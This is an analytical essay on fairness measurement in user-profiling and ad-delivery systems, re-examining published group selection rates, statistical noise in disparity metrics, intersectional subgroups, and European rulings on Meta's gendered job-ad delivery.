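In a 2024 study, Purificato and colleagues measured the fairness of CatGCN and RHGN with two age groups, and then with three to seven. They used four datasets, covering Alibaba shoppers, JD shoppers, users of the Pokec social network and NBA players. The Alibaba data came with seven age groups and the JD data with five. The researchers used exact ages to create five groups for Pokec and three for the NBA. The models predicted spending for the shoppers, field of work for the Pokec users and salary for the players.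 The researchers ran the experiments 40 times for each of four fairness metrics.

With two age groups, the study judged 15 of the 32 combinations of dataset, model and metric to be fair. With the finer groups, it found at least one advantaged or disadvantaged group in 14 of those 15.

Its main example is RHGN on the Alibaba data, where the positive class is a middle or high level of spending:

| Age group | Share of users | Selection rate | Merged group |
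| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | 21.74% | 0.81 | A |
| s1 | 1.61% | 0.91 | A |
| s2 | 17.56% | 0.91 | A |
| s3 | 23.72% | 0.92 | A |
| s4 | 30.83% | 0.89 | B |
| s5 | 4.53% | 0.72 | B |
| s6 | 0.01% | 0.78 | B |

The study gives merged selection rates of 0.887 for group A and 0.797 for group B, a gap of nine percentage points. But group A includes s0, which has a low rate, and group B includes s4, which has a high rate. If a shop responded to the gap by lowering the cutoff for everyone in B, it would send more offers to s4 but no more to s0.

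However, the merged rates seem wrong. They equal the plain averages of the rates in the table: (0.81 + 0.91 + 0.91 + 0.92) / 4 is 0.8875, and (0.89 + 0.72 + 0.78) / 3 is 0.797. A plain average gives s6, which has about 17 users, as much weight as s4, which has about 51,000. A selection rate is the share of people selected, so larger age groups should count for more. Weighted by the group shares in the table, the merged rates are 0.880 and 0.868, and the gap shrinks from nine points to about one.

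The weights are approximate because the researchers measured the rates on a test set whose age shares may differ from those of the whole dataset. But B's rate could be as low as 0.797 only if more than half of its test users came from s5 and s6. Those two groups make up 13% of B in the dataset, and a random split would not raise that share above half.

The corrected gap of 0.012 is also close to the +0.019 that the researchers found for RHGN on the Alibaba data when they kept the signs. This is only weak confirmation, because according to Purificato's thesis, the signed runs predicted gender and used different age groups, whereas nearly all the rates in the table match the thesis's results for spending.

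The corrected example still supports the claim that merging hides disadvantaged groups. Instead of helping the wrong people, as it would with the published rates, the shop would see two nearly equal groups and do nothing, although selection rates range from 0.72 to 0.92. Having fewer big spenders only partly explains the lower rates in s0 and s5, because RHGN also correctly identified less of the positive class there, 87% in s0 and 84% in s5, compared with 94% in s1, s2 and s3.

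Another set of figures in the study is inconsistent. In the thesis's charts for CatGCN on the same task, the model correctly classifies at most 66% of either true class in any age group. Its overall accuracy is an average of these rates, so it cannot be above 66%, but the study reports 77.6%. Either the accuracy and the group rates come from different predictions, or one of them is wrong. This does not affect the arithmetic of merging, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact rates.

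### Where the line falls

The researchers divided the Alibaba users between s3 and s4 to get "a clear separation between the two groups". They could have put the line elsewhere, and the same predictions would then have produced a different gap. The rates below are weighted by the number of users in each age group:

| First group | Second group | Selection rates | Signed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
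| s0 | s1 to s6 | 0.81 / 0.89 | −0.08 |
| s0 to s2 | s3 to s6 | 0.86 / 0.89 | −0.03 |
| s0 to s3 | s4 to s6 | 0.88 / 0.87 | +0.01 |
| s0 to s4 | s5 and s6 | 0.88 / 0.72 | +0.16 |

Moving the line changes both the size of the gap and which side is worse off. A company that wanted to pass a fairness test could choose the third row. Even an evaluator without that motive would need a reason for the choice that did not depend on the results, such as a legal age limit.

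CatGCN's predictions for the JD data show the same problem. Its selection rates for the five age groups were 0.77, 0.75, 0.78, 0.72 and 0.71. The first two groups are under 35 and the others are over 35. Weighted by size, the merged rates are 0.765 and 0.763, and the model passed the study's two-group fairness test. The third group has the highest rate and contains half of all users, so it offsets the low rates of the two groups merged with it.

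Even the membership of the merged JD groups is uncertain. Purificato and colleagues report that the two groups contain 67.12% and 32.88% of users. These figures match the shares of the separate age groups only if the fifth group, with 1.76% of users, is counted as under 35, but the paper's text puts it in the other merged group. The merged rates are almost equal either way.

### Splitting the predicted class

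The study also objects to merging the classes a model predicts, such as Alibaba's middle and high spending levels. It therefore extends its metrics to any number of classes, but it requires each score to be equal "across every class and group", which is too strict.

Equality across groups is a fairness requirement. For example, it might require the model to put the same share of each age group in the high-spending class. Equality across classes would require the model to put a third of users in each class, although 32% are low spenders, 60% are middle spenders and 7% are high spenders. A perfect classifier would fail to meet this second requirement even if every age group had the same spending habits.

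This requirement also affects how the researchers interpret their results. CatGCN put 56% of age group s3 in the combined middle and high class. When trained on three classes, it put 26% in the middle class and 27% in the high class. The researchers describe the two spending levels as advantaged when combined and disadvantaged when separate. But dividing a class in two always leaves a smaller share in each part, and doing so did not make the users in s3 worse off.

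Comparing age groups within each class is still useful. Suppose a shop gives small discounts to predicted middle spenders and large ones to predicted high spenders. It puts 40% of age group A in the middle class and 10% in the high class, and does the reverse for age group B. Half of each group gets a discount, so the merged class shows no gap, but members of group B are four times as likely to get a large discount.

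Separate classes can also reveal a failure that affects every group. When RHGN predicted the three spending levels, the gaps between age groups for high spenders were tiny only because the model identified just 1% to 3% of the true high spenders in each group. The two-class version had true positive rates (TPRs) of 0.84 to 0.94 because it merged the middle and high levels, so a high spender predicted as either counted as correct.

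### Training runs and samples of people

Purificato and colleagues compared every pair of age groups with a Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences were due to chance. Each of the 40 training runs gives one rate per group, so the test ranks 80 rates for each pair and checks whether one group's rates tend to be higher. Seven groups make 21 pairs, and with that many tests some differences would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows.

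This procedure tests whether a difference would persist if someone trained the model again on the same data, but not whether it would persist with other users. More training runs make the test more sensitive but don't add users to the sample. Suppose a test set includes five users from one age group, and the model selects the same four of them in every run. The group's rate is always 0.80, which over 40 runs would be significantly lower than a steady 0.90 in another group. But if the model had also selected the fifth user, the rate would have been 1.00.

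The smallest Alibaba age group, s6, has only about 17 users in the entire dataset, yet the study lists it as advantaged in two of its eight Alibaba comparisons. Even if all of them were in the test set, RHGN's selection rate of 0.78 for s6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.91, which includes the rates of nearly every other age group.

The low rates in the larger groups, s0 and s5, are unlikely to be due to sampling error, although the study's own test could not establish this. Group s0 has about 36,000 users and s5 has about 7,600. Even if only a tenth of s5 were in the test set, the confidence interval around its rate of 0.72 would be about 0.69 to 0.75, well below the rates of the four largest groups.

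The NBA results are less certain, since the dataset has only 403 players. RHGN predicted a top salary for 41% of players aged 25 to 30 and 67% of those over 30. If a quarter of the players were in the test set, the 95% interval for this 26-point gap would run from about 1 to 51 points.

### How chance inflates an absolute gap

Gaps vary between samples of people as well as between training runs. If a model treats two groups equally, the signed gaps from many samples average zero, but the absolute gaps average above zero because they cannot cancel.

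For two groups with the same true rate p and n people each, the expected absolute gap is approximately:

0.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If two groups have the same true rate of 0.5, the average absolute gap between their measured rates is about 0.056 with 100 users per group and about 0.006 with 10,000. With 100 users per group, a perfectly fair model's gap would exceed a tolerance of 0.1 about one time in seven.

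The inflation is largest for models that are nearly fair and shrinks as the true gap grows, because chance is then less likely to reverse the gap's sign. With 100 users per group and rates near 0.5, a true gap of 0.05 produces an average absolute gap of about 0.07, whereas a true gap of 0.20 produces an average of almost exactly 0.20.

For error rates, n is the number of people in the relevant true class. In the online shop, the TPR for group B is calculated from its 300 high spenders, not from all 1,000 of its users.

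More groups make the problem worse. Suppose 4,000 users all have a true selection rate of 0.5, and an evaluator reports the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, as Fairlearn does by default. The expected result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the users:

| Division of 4,000 users | Expected difference with no true disparity |
| --- | --- |
| 2 groups of 2,000 | 0.01 |
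| 5 groups of 800 | 0.04 |
| 10 groups of 400 | 0.08 |
| 40 groups of 100 | 0.22 |

Smaller groups have noisier rates, and having more groups makes an extreme value more likely. A model that treats everyone the same would pass a tolerance of 0.1 in the first row and almost certainly fail it in the last.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the problem affects six measures of differences among many groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest, the ratio of the highest to the lowest, the average distance from the mean, and the variance. In simulations of about 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups, every measure was too high on average.

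This can distort comparisons between attributes as well as the result for a single attribute. If an evaluator divided the same people into 15 equal-sized age groups and then into 40 equal-sized language groups, the model would probably seem less fair by language, even if the true differences were identical. A developer might then sacrifice accuracy to fix a disparity that did not exist.

### Correcting the bias

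Lum and colleagues base their correction on the variance because its bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

A standard error measures how much a group's rate would typically vary from sample to sample. Measured differences between groups combine true differences with sampling noise, so an evaluator can estimate the noise and subtract it.

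One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people, and the model is right about each person with probability 0.8, so the true variance in accuracy between groups is zero. Each group's squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the measured variance also averages about 0.0032. This corresponds to a typical gap of nearly six percentage points between a group's accuracy and the average. Subtracting 0.0032 makes the expected result zero.

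An evaluator would also want an interval around the result. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws people at random from the existing sample, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values serve as the interval.

The bootstrap goes wrong here because it adds noise of its own. The original sample already differs from the population by chance, and each redrawn sample differs from the original by chance as well. The noise in a redrawn group rate is therefore almost twice as large, and subtracting it once leaves about half of it behind. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" method subtracts both parts. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

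| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model treated all groups equally, the uncorrected intervals never included zero, so an evaluator who relied on them would have wrongly concluded every time that the model was unfair.

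Lum and colleagues also tried the method on the Adult dataset, which has 1994 census records for 48,842 people. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 and compared its results across five racial groups and eight age bands. The oldest band had only 0.1% of the people in the test set, or about 15. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR by race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

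Because the interval includes zero, these data cannot rule out equal TPRs. The interval may also include a serious disparity, which is more likely when groups are small, so the result does not show that the model was equally good for everyone. The variance also shares the main weakness of an absolute gap, since it does not identify which groups are worse off. An evaluator would still need to report each group's rate.

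### Combinations of traits

Groups become small quickly when evaluators combine traits. The five racial groups and eight age bands in the Adult data make 40 combinations, and many contain very few people. Leaving out the smallest groups would reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalise the people in them.

Combinations of traits are worth checking despite the noise, because a model can seem fair on each trait separately and still treat some combinations badly. Suppose a shop has equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women as customers. It sends offers to 70% each of the younger men and older women, but to only 30% each of the younger women and older men. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, younger customers and older customers, so comparing by age or gender alone would not detect the difference.

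Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) called this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They proposed checking a large collection of subgroups defined by combinations of traits. For selection rates, the score of each subgroup is:

subgroup's share of the population × absolute difference between its rate and the overall rate

A model passes if no subgroup's score exceeds a chosen limit. In the shop, each of the four combinations scores 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Finding the worst subgroup can be very hard when there are many possible combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that in general it is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution.

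Multiplying by the subgroup's share prevents a handful of people from determining the result, but it also gives small groups low scores even when they are seriously disadvantaged. For RHGN on the Alibaba data, the overall selection rate is about 0.876. The score is 0.014 for s0 and 0.007 for s5, although s5's selection rate is more than twice as far below the overall rate as s0's. The score for s6 is 0.00001, and it would be less than 0.0001 even if the model selected nobody in that group. The score is therefore reasonable for deciding where a correction would reach the most people, but it is a poor test of whether anyone is treated unfairly.

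### Intervals for a signed gap

When there are only two groups, an evaluator can calculate an interval for the signed gap directly. For two independent groups with rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, an approximate 95% interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

Classifier 1 in the online shop has selection rates of 0.56 and 0.38, with 1,000 users in each group. The gap is +0.18, and its interval is about +0.14 to +0.22. With only 100 users per group, the interval would be about +0.04 to +0.32. Group B is behind in both cases, but in the second the disadvantage could be either slight or very large. (The approximation works badly for very small groups and for rates near 0 or 1.)

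The sign is especially useful when the gap is small. If two groups of 100 users each have selection rates of 0.52 and 0.49, the interval for the signed gap is about −0.11 to +0.17, so either group could have the lower underlying rate. Someone who saw only an absolute gap of 0.03 could mistake it for evidence of near-equality.

An evaluator can also work out beforehand whether a group is large enough to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 0.80 and 0.90, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs about 200 people in each group. A sample of 17 is far too small, and an evaluator who finds no significant gap for such a group has learned very little. The evaluator can collect more data, combine several months of records, or report that the group's treatment is unknown. Merging the group with a larger one would give a more precise estimate, but that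 estimate would mostly describe the larger group.

These calculations require the evaluator to know who belongs to each group. Sometimes the evaluator has only a probability, such as an estimated 70% chance that a user is over 35. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines the errors this introduces into measures of disparity.

Such errors can hide part of a gap. Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of 0.80 and 0.60, and an evaluator mistakenly puts 20% of each group in the other. If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's predictions, the measured rates are 0.76 and 0.64, and the measured gap is 0.12 instead of 0.20. A larger sample would not help, because the evaluator would keep mixing the groups in the same proportions.

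*De-Biasing the Bias* provides formulas for the error, a way to test how the result changes with the assumed accuracy of the probabilities, and limits on the error for certain metrics. It warns that the error may be large when the average probability of belonging to a group differs greatly from the group's true share of the population. An evaluator who has to guess people's ages therefore needs a sample of users whose ages are known, or at least reliable figures for the size of each age group.

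## What this means for people who are profiled

Researchers study fairness in user profiling because they expect unequal predictions to harm people. Purificato and colleagues argue that groups a system models less well will "inevitably receive less effective services", such as advertisements and recommendations. Purificato and De Luca made a similar argument at their 2023 workshop, and added that an operator who sees only an absolute gap cannot design a remedy for the disadvantaged group. It follows that an operator who guesses the wrong group could deepen the harm.

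The experiments behind the first claim measured predictions, not services. Nobody received an advert or a recommendation because of what CatGCN or RHGN predicted. A gap in true positive rates (TPRs) leads to a worse service only if several other things are true:

1. The company uses the predicted trait to decide what people see.
2. Nothing else it knows, such as a person's recent clicks, corrects a wrong prediction.
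3. What people see because of the mistake is worse for them than what they would have seen otherwise.

Any of these can fail. A shop that recommends products directly from people's clicks may never use a predicted gender. A woman the model labels male may want the headphones advertised to her. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong, although the claim is plausible for services that rely heavily on predicted traits.

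### Measured differences in recommendations

In *Assessing Unfairness in GNN-Based Recommender Systems*, Chizari, Tajfar and Moreno-García came closer to measuring a service. They tested eight recommendation models, four of them GNNs, on public data about films, music and books, and compared the quality of each model's top ten recommendations for users of different genders and ages.

The main measure, NDCG, gives a list a higher score when the items the user actually chose are nearer the top. If the user chose only one item, a list scores 1 with that item in first place, 0.5 with it in third, and 0 without it.

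The gaps depended on the model and the data. For films, a graph neural network (GNN) called SGL had the lowest scores and the largest gap between men and women, while the other GNNs had only minor gaps. For music, only SGL and LightGCN had significant gender gaps. Older women got the worst music recommendations of any subgroup, but three of the models gave older women better film recommendations than they gave other people.

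Chizari and colleagues suggest that the poor music results came from having few older women in the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because older users were also scarce in the film data. With so few people, chance could have produced either result.

These tests also used past behaviour instead of a live service, so a song that a user would have loved but never came across counted as a bad recommendation.

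Making predictions fairer may not make recommendations fairer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Bias Analysis in Graph-Based Personalization Systems*, Ahire, Correia and colleagues simulated a "people you may know" feature on data from the social network Pokec. They trained an ordinary graph neural network and two fairness-aware ones, then recommended to each user the people with the most similar profiles. The fairness-aware models could reduce gaps in the predicted classes, but the user profiles they produced could still cluster by group.

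The recommender uses the profiles and ignores the predicted classes, so it can keep regions apart even if the classifier's selection rates are equal. In one of the Pokec datasets, 34% of users lived in the capital region, so random recommendations would fill about a third of a capital resident's list with other capital residents. If the actual share were 80%, the recommender would be keeping the regions apart.

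### When a label helps and when it hurts

Even if predictions do affect services, an evaluator still has to decide which outcome is good for the user. In the online shop example so far, users labeled as high spenders get premium offers. But a shop could also use the label to charge them more, assuming they can afford it. The table shows the results under each policy for Classifier 2, which labels equal numbers of users in each group as high spenders.

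| Classifier 2 | Group A / group B | If the label brings offers | If the label brings higher prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 0.47 / 0.47 | Equal | Equal |
| False positive rate | 0.05 / 0.29 | B gains, because more of its ordinary customers get offers | B loses, because more of its ordinary customers pay extra |
| False negative rate | 0.25 / 0.10 | A loses, because more of its high spenders miss out | A gains, because more of its high spenders avoid the extra charge |

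The predictions and the gaps, signed or absolute, are the same whether the label brings offers or higher prices. But group A is worse off on both error rates if it brings offers, while group B is worse off on both if it brings higher prices. If a developer lowered group A's cutoff to get its members more offers, not knowing that the shop used the label to raise prices, more of them would pay extra.

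Gambling adverts raise a different problem, because a correct prediction benefits the advertiser but can harm the user. If a classifier looks for people who are likely to place a bet, someone who is trying to stop gambling may be a true positive, and the advert may harm that person more than anyone else. Equal opportunity would require the same true positive rate in every group, but a group with a lower rate would be better protected. Comparing error rates makes sense as a test of fairness to users only if correct predictions are good for them.

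*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites audits of online advertising that found both kinds of disadvantage. Adverts for software engineering jobs went more often to men, so women saw too few of them. Adverts for predatory colleges went more often to Black users, who saw too many.

An advert can harm someone who never sees it. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertising system was more likely to show adverts for arrest records on searches for Black names than on searches for white names. These adverts put people at risk when an employer or landlord looks up their name.

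### Who sees a job advert

An advertiser can aim an advert equally at men and women and still reach mostly one of them. The platform decides which eligible users see it, usually by holding an auction each time there is space to fill. On Meta's platforms, according to Imana and colleagues, adverts compete on this quantity:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a garage bids $2 to advertise a mechanic's job, and the advert's quality score is 0.01. If the platform predicts a 3% chance that a man will click, the advert's total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07. If it predicts a 2% chance for a woman, the total value is 0.05. In an auction against a rival advert with a total value of 0.06, the platform would show the job to the man but not the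 woman, even though the garage didn't ask it to favour men.

Competition can have the same effect without any difference in predicted interest. Corpus and Koenecke cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which an advert for jobs in science and engineering reached more men because women were more expensive to reach.

Global Witness, a campaign organisation, tested Facebook job adverts in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. KVIA reported that adverts for mechanics went mainly to men and those for preschool teachers mainly to women. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that men made up 91% of the audience for the mechanic adverts, or about ten men for every woman. The skew is very large, but the audience figures alone can't show how much of it came from predicted clicks and how much from the price of reaching women.

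These findings led the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes to file complaints, and two equality bodies ruled against Meta in 2025.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* discusses the decision. The Institute applied Dutch equal treatment law, which the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira notes is based on EU law. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the Institute also held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. In 2023, the Institute had similarly told the dating app Breeze that it could, and should, change its algorithm to prevent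 discrimination.

France's Défenseur des droits reached the same conclusion about Meta on 10 October. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the regulator's finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body can fine a company.

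Both decisions concern disparate impact, because the discrimination they found is in who sees the adverts. If women do click on mechanic adverts less often, a platform could predict every user's behaviour accurately and still show women far fewer of these jobs. The profiling researchers warn that groups will get worse services when models are less accurate about them, but their argument leaves out the fact that an accurate model can also give a group a worse service.

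### One campaign, two directions of skew

Corpus and Koenecke studied a real campaign in which the direction of the gap mattered. A US state agency was advertising on Google Search to promote a website with advice and grants for small businesses. Women owned fewer of the state's businesses than men, and the agency wanted men and women to see the adverts equally often.

The agency ran two versions of the campaign for 31 weeks in 2024. It told Google to maximize clicks in one and conversions in the other, where a conversion was a second click on something useful within the website. Among users whom Google had labelled male or female, men received 55.0% of the views in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign.

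A possible reason for the difference is that men clicked on the adverts more often, while women were marginally more likely to go on to use the website. If so, a campaign that counts clicks as success will favour men even if women get slightly more use out of the service.

The researchers then replaced each campaign with one for men and one for women and split the budget equally between them. Google couldn't assign a gender to some users, and it doesn't let advertisers target these "unknown" users on their own. The researchers therefore also tried campaigns that combined them with either men or women. The table shows men's share of the views, again excluding unknown users.

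| Campaign | Original | Men and women separately | With unknown users added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise clicks | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.547 |
| Maximise conversions | 0.486 | 0.526 | 0.494 |

Targeting men and women separately helped in the clicks campaign, where it would have shown the adverts to more than 4,000 additional women at the original campaign's scale. In the conversions campaign, the same remedy turned a small skew towards women into a larger one towards men. The distance from an equal split grew from 1.4 percentage points to 2.6.

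The remedy overshot because equal spending did not produce equal delivery. When the researchers targeted women and men separately, views by women cost more, so the same money bought fewer of them. The conversions campaign needed a small shift towards men, but the shift it got was too large. An agency that knew only the absolute distances, 5.0 and 1.4 points, could not have known that the two campaigns needed opposite corrections.

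Adding unknown users made the campaigns cheaper, and Corpus and Koenecke recommend it as a compromise between cost and equality. It also avoids excluding people, which is a good reason to use it for a public service. But in the clicks campaign, the figure only moved from 0.550 to 0.547, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in the new figure (99% interval 0.533 to 0.561). The new campaigns ran for only six weeks, so a longer test might give a clearer answer.

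### Did Meta's housing system help users?

Meta built the Variance Reduction System for housing adverts under its 2022 settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice said the system would "substantially reduce" the differences between the people eligible to see a housing advert and the people who saw it. The court's supervision was to last until June 2026, according to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*.

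The system's measure of disparity, the "variance", is an absolute gap. If women's expected share of an advert's views is 50%, the variance is 10% whether they receive 40% or 60%.

Meta did not have to bring every advert below a fixed limit. It had to keep a minimum share of housing adverts below 10% and another share below 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the independent review that the settlement required, gives these results for adverts with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024:

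| Measure | Variance limit | Required share of adverts | Achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse recalculated the figures and got exactly the same results, but it used totals that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test adverts and could not examine Meta's internal data, so it had little way to check whether the totals were right.

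The targets also leave out the direction of the gaps. Imagine 1,000 housing adverts with 1,000 views each, and suppose that women should receive half the views. If every advert gives women 46%, each has a variance of 4% and passes both limits, but women lose 40,000 of the 500,000 views they should have had. If half the adverts gave women 46% and the other half 54%, the compliance figures would be identical and women would lose nothing overall. Readers can't tell these two situations apart from the table, but someone with the data Meta gave the reviewer could, because those data include each group's views for every advert.

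Another weakness is that the targets count large and small adverts equally. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 US political adverts on Meta's platforms as a stand-in for housing adverts, and the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. Under the settlement, Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, by exempting the largest adverts. The study gives no evidence that Meta did this.

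Tests with real adverts give a better idea of what the system achieved. It made a clear difference by race, but there was less to correct by gender, where the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 tests. The exact variances are uncertain because the researchers couldn't see Meta's expected shares. They estimated those shares from the average results with the system switched on, so those results look close to the target partly because of how the target was estimated.

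The shift in who saw the adverts doesn't depend on that estimate. Imana and colleagues ran a hair-product advert under different labels, showing it to three audiences each time. Black users accounted for 60% to 65% of views with the system off, 43% to 44% with the housing label, and 55% to 60% with an employment or credit label. The system seems to have had a much weaker effect in those last two categories, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily.

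Meeting the targets made the delivery of housing adverts more even. Whether it helped users is less clear, since the system also reduced the number of people who saw the adverts and sometimes narrowed the gap by showing them less to both groups. Views also don't show whether anyone found a home. To learn that, a researcher would have to follow people from the advert to an enquiry and then to a lease.

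### The privacy objection

An evaluator can't compare groups without knowing, or guessing, who belongs to them, so critics object that measuring discrimination gives companies a reason to collect more sensitive data. Corpus and Koenecke take the objection seriously even though their study depends on Google's gender labels. Google infers many of those labels from browsing, and users have little control over them. The labels also put people into two genders or none. Data bought elsewhere may be no better, since earlier research found that some data brokers' demographic labels were less accurate than a coin flip.

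One reply is that platforms already infer these traits because advertisers pay for targeting, and using an existing label to check for discrimination intrudes less than creating a new one. That is fair for gender on Google, but it doesn't apply to traits that a company has no other reason to record.

A company can also avoid storing the trait. Meta doesn't keep users' race in its database. It estimates race from surnames and postal areas, then adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. This makes the measurement less reliable. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to how certain an estimate had to be before Meta used it, and that the noise could also affect them, but concluded that neither problem changed its finding that Meta had complied.

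Outside auditors can also get people's race and gender from public records. Imana and colleagues used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, so they didn't need Meta to tell them anyone's race. However, they had to upload voters' names and locations to Meta, and few places publish such records.

People who avoid classification are a harder problem because the fairness measure may also leave them out. Both Meta's gender calculation and the Google study exclude users of unknown gender. Corpus and Koenecke cite evidence that such users are more likely to be non-binary or to have little online activity, which correlates with low income. To check how much the omission mattered, they simulated different mixes of men and women among the unknown users. Under most of these mixes, their combined campaigns still came closer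 to an equal split than the original ones. Because the simulations treated everyone as male or female, they could not show how the adverts reached non-binary people.

The claim that groups lose out when a system models them less well assumes that people want the system to know them, which is doubtful for some traits and some users. CatGCN and RHGN predicted users' gender from their shopping, so a more accurate model would correctly infer a personal trait for more people. If a model is less accurate for older users, a developer could close the gap by collecting more data about them, but some of them might prefer irrelevant adverts to having more data collected.

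In the European Union, the rules depend on the trait. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using any personal data. It also bans the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are not special categories. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Systems that target job adverts count as high-risk, but a shop's model of customer spending generally does not.

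The online shop could therefore compare its age bands if it had an ordinary legal basis for using customers' ages. To compare ethnic groups, it would probably have to ask customers for explicit consent. It would then know the size of the gap only among those who agreed, who might differ from those who refused.
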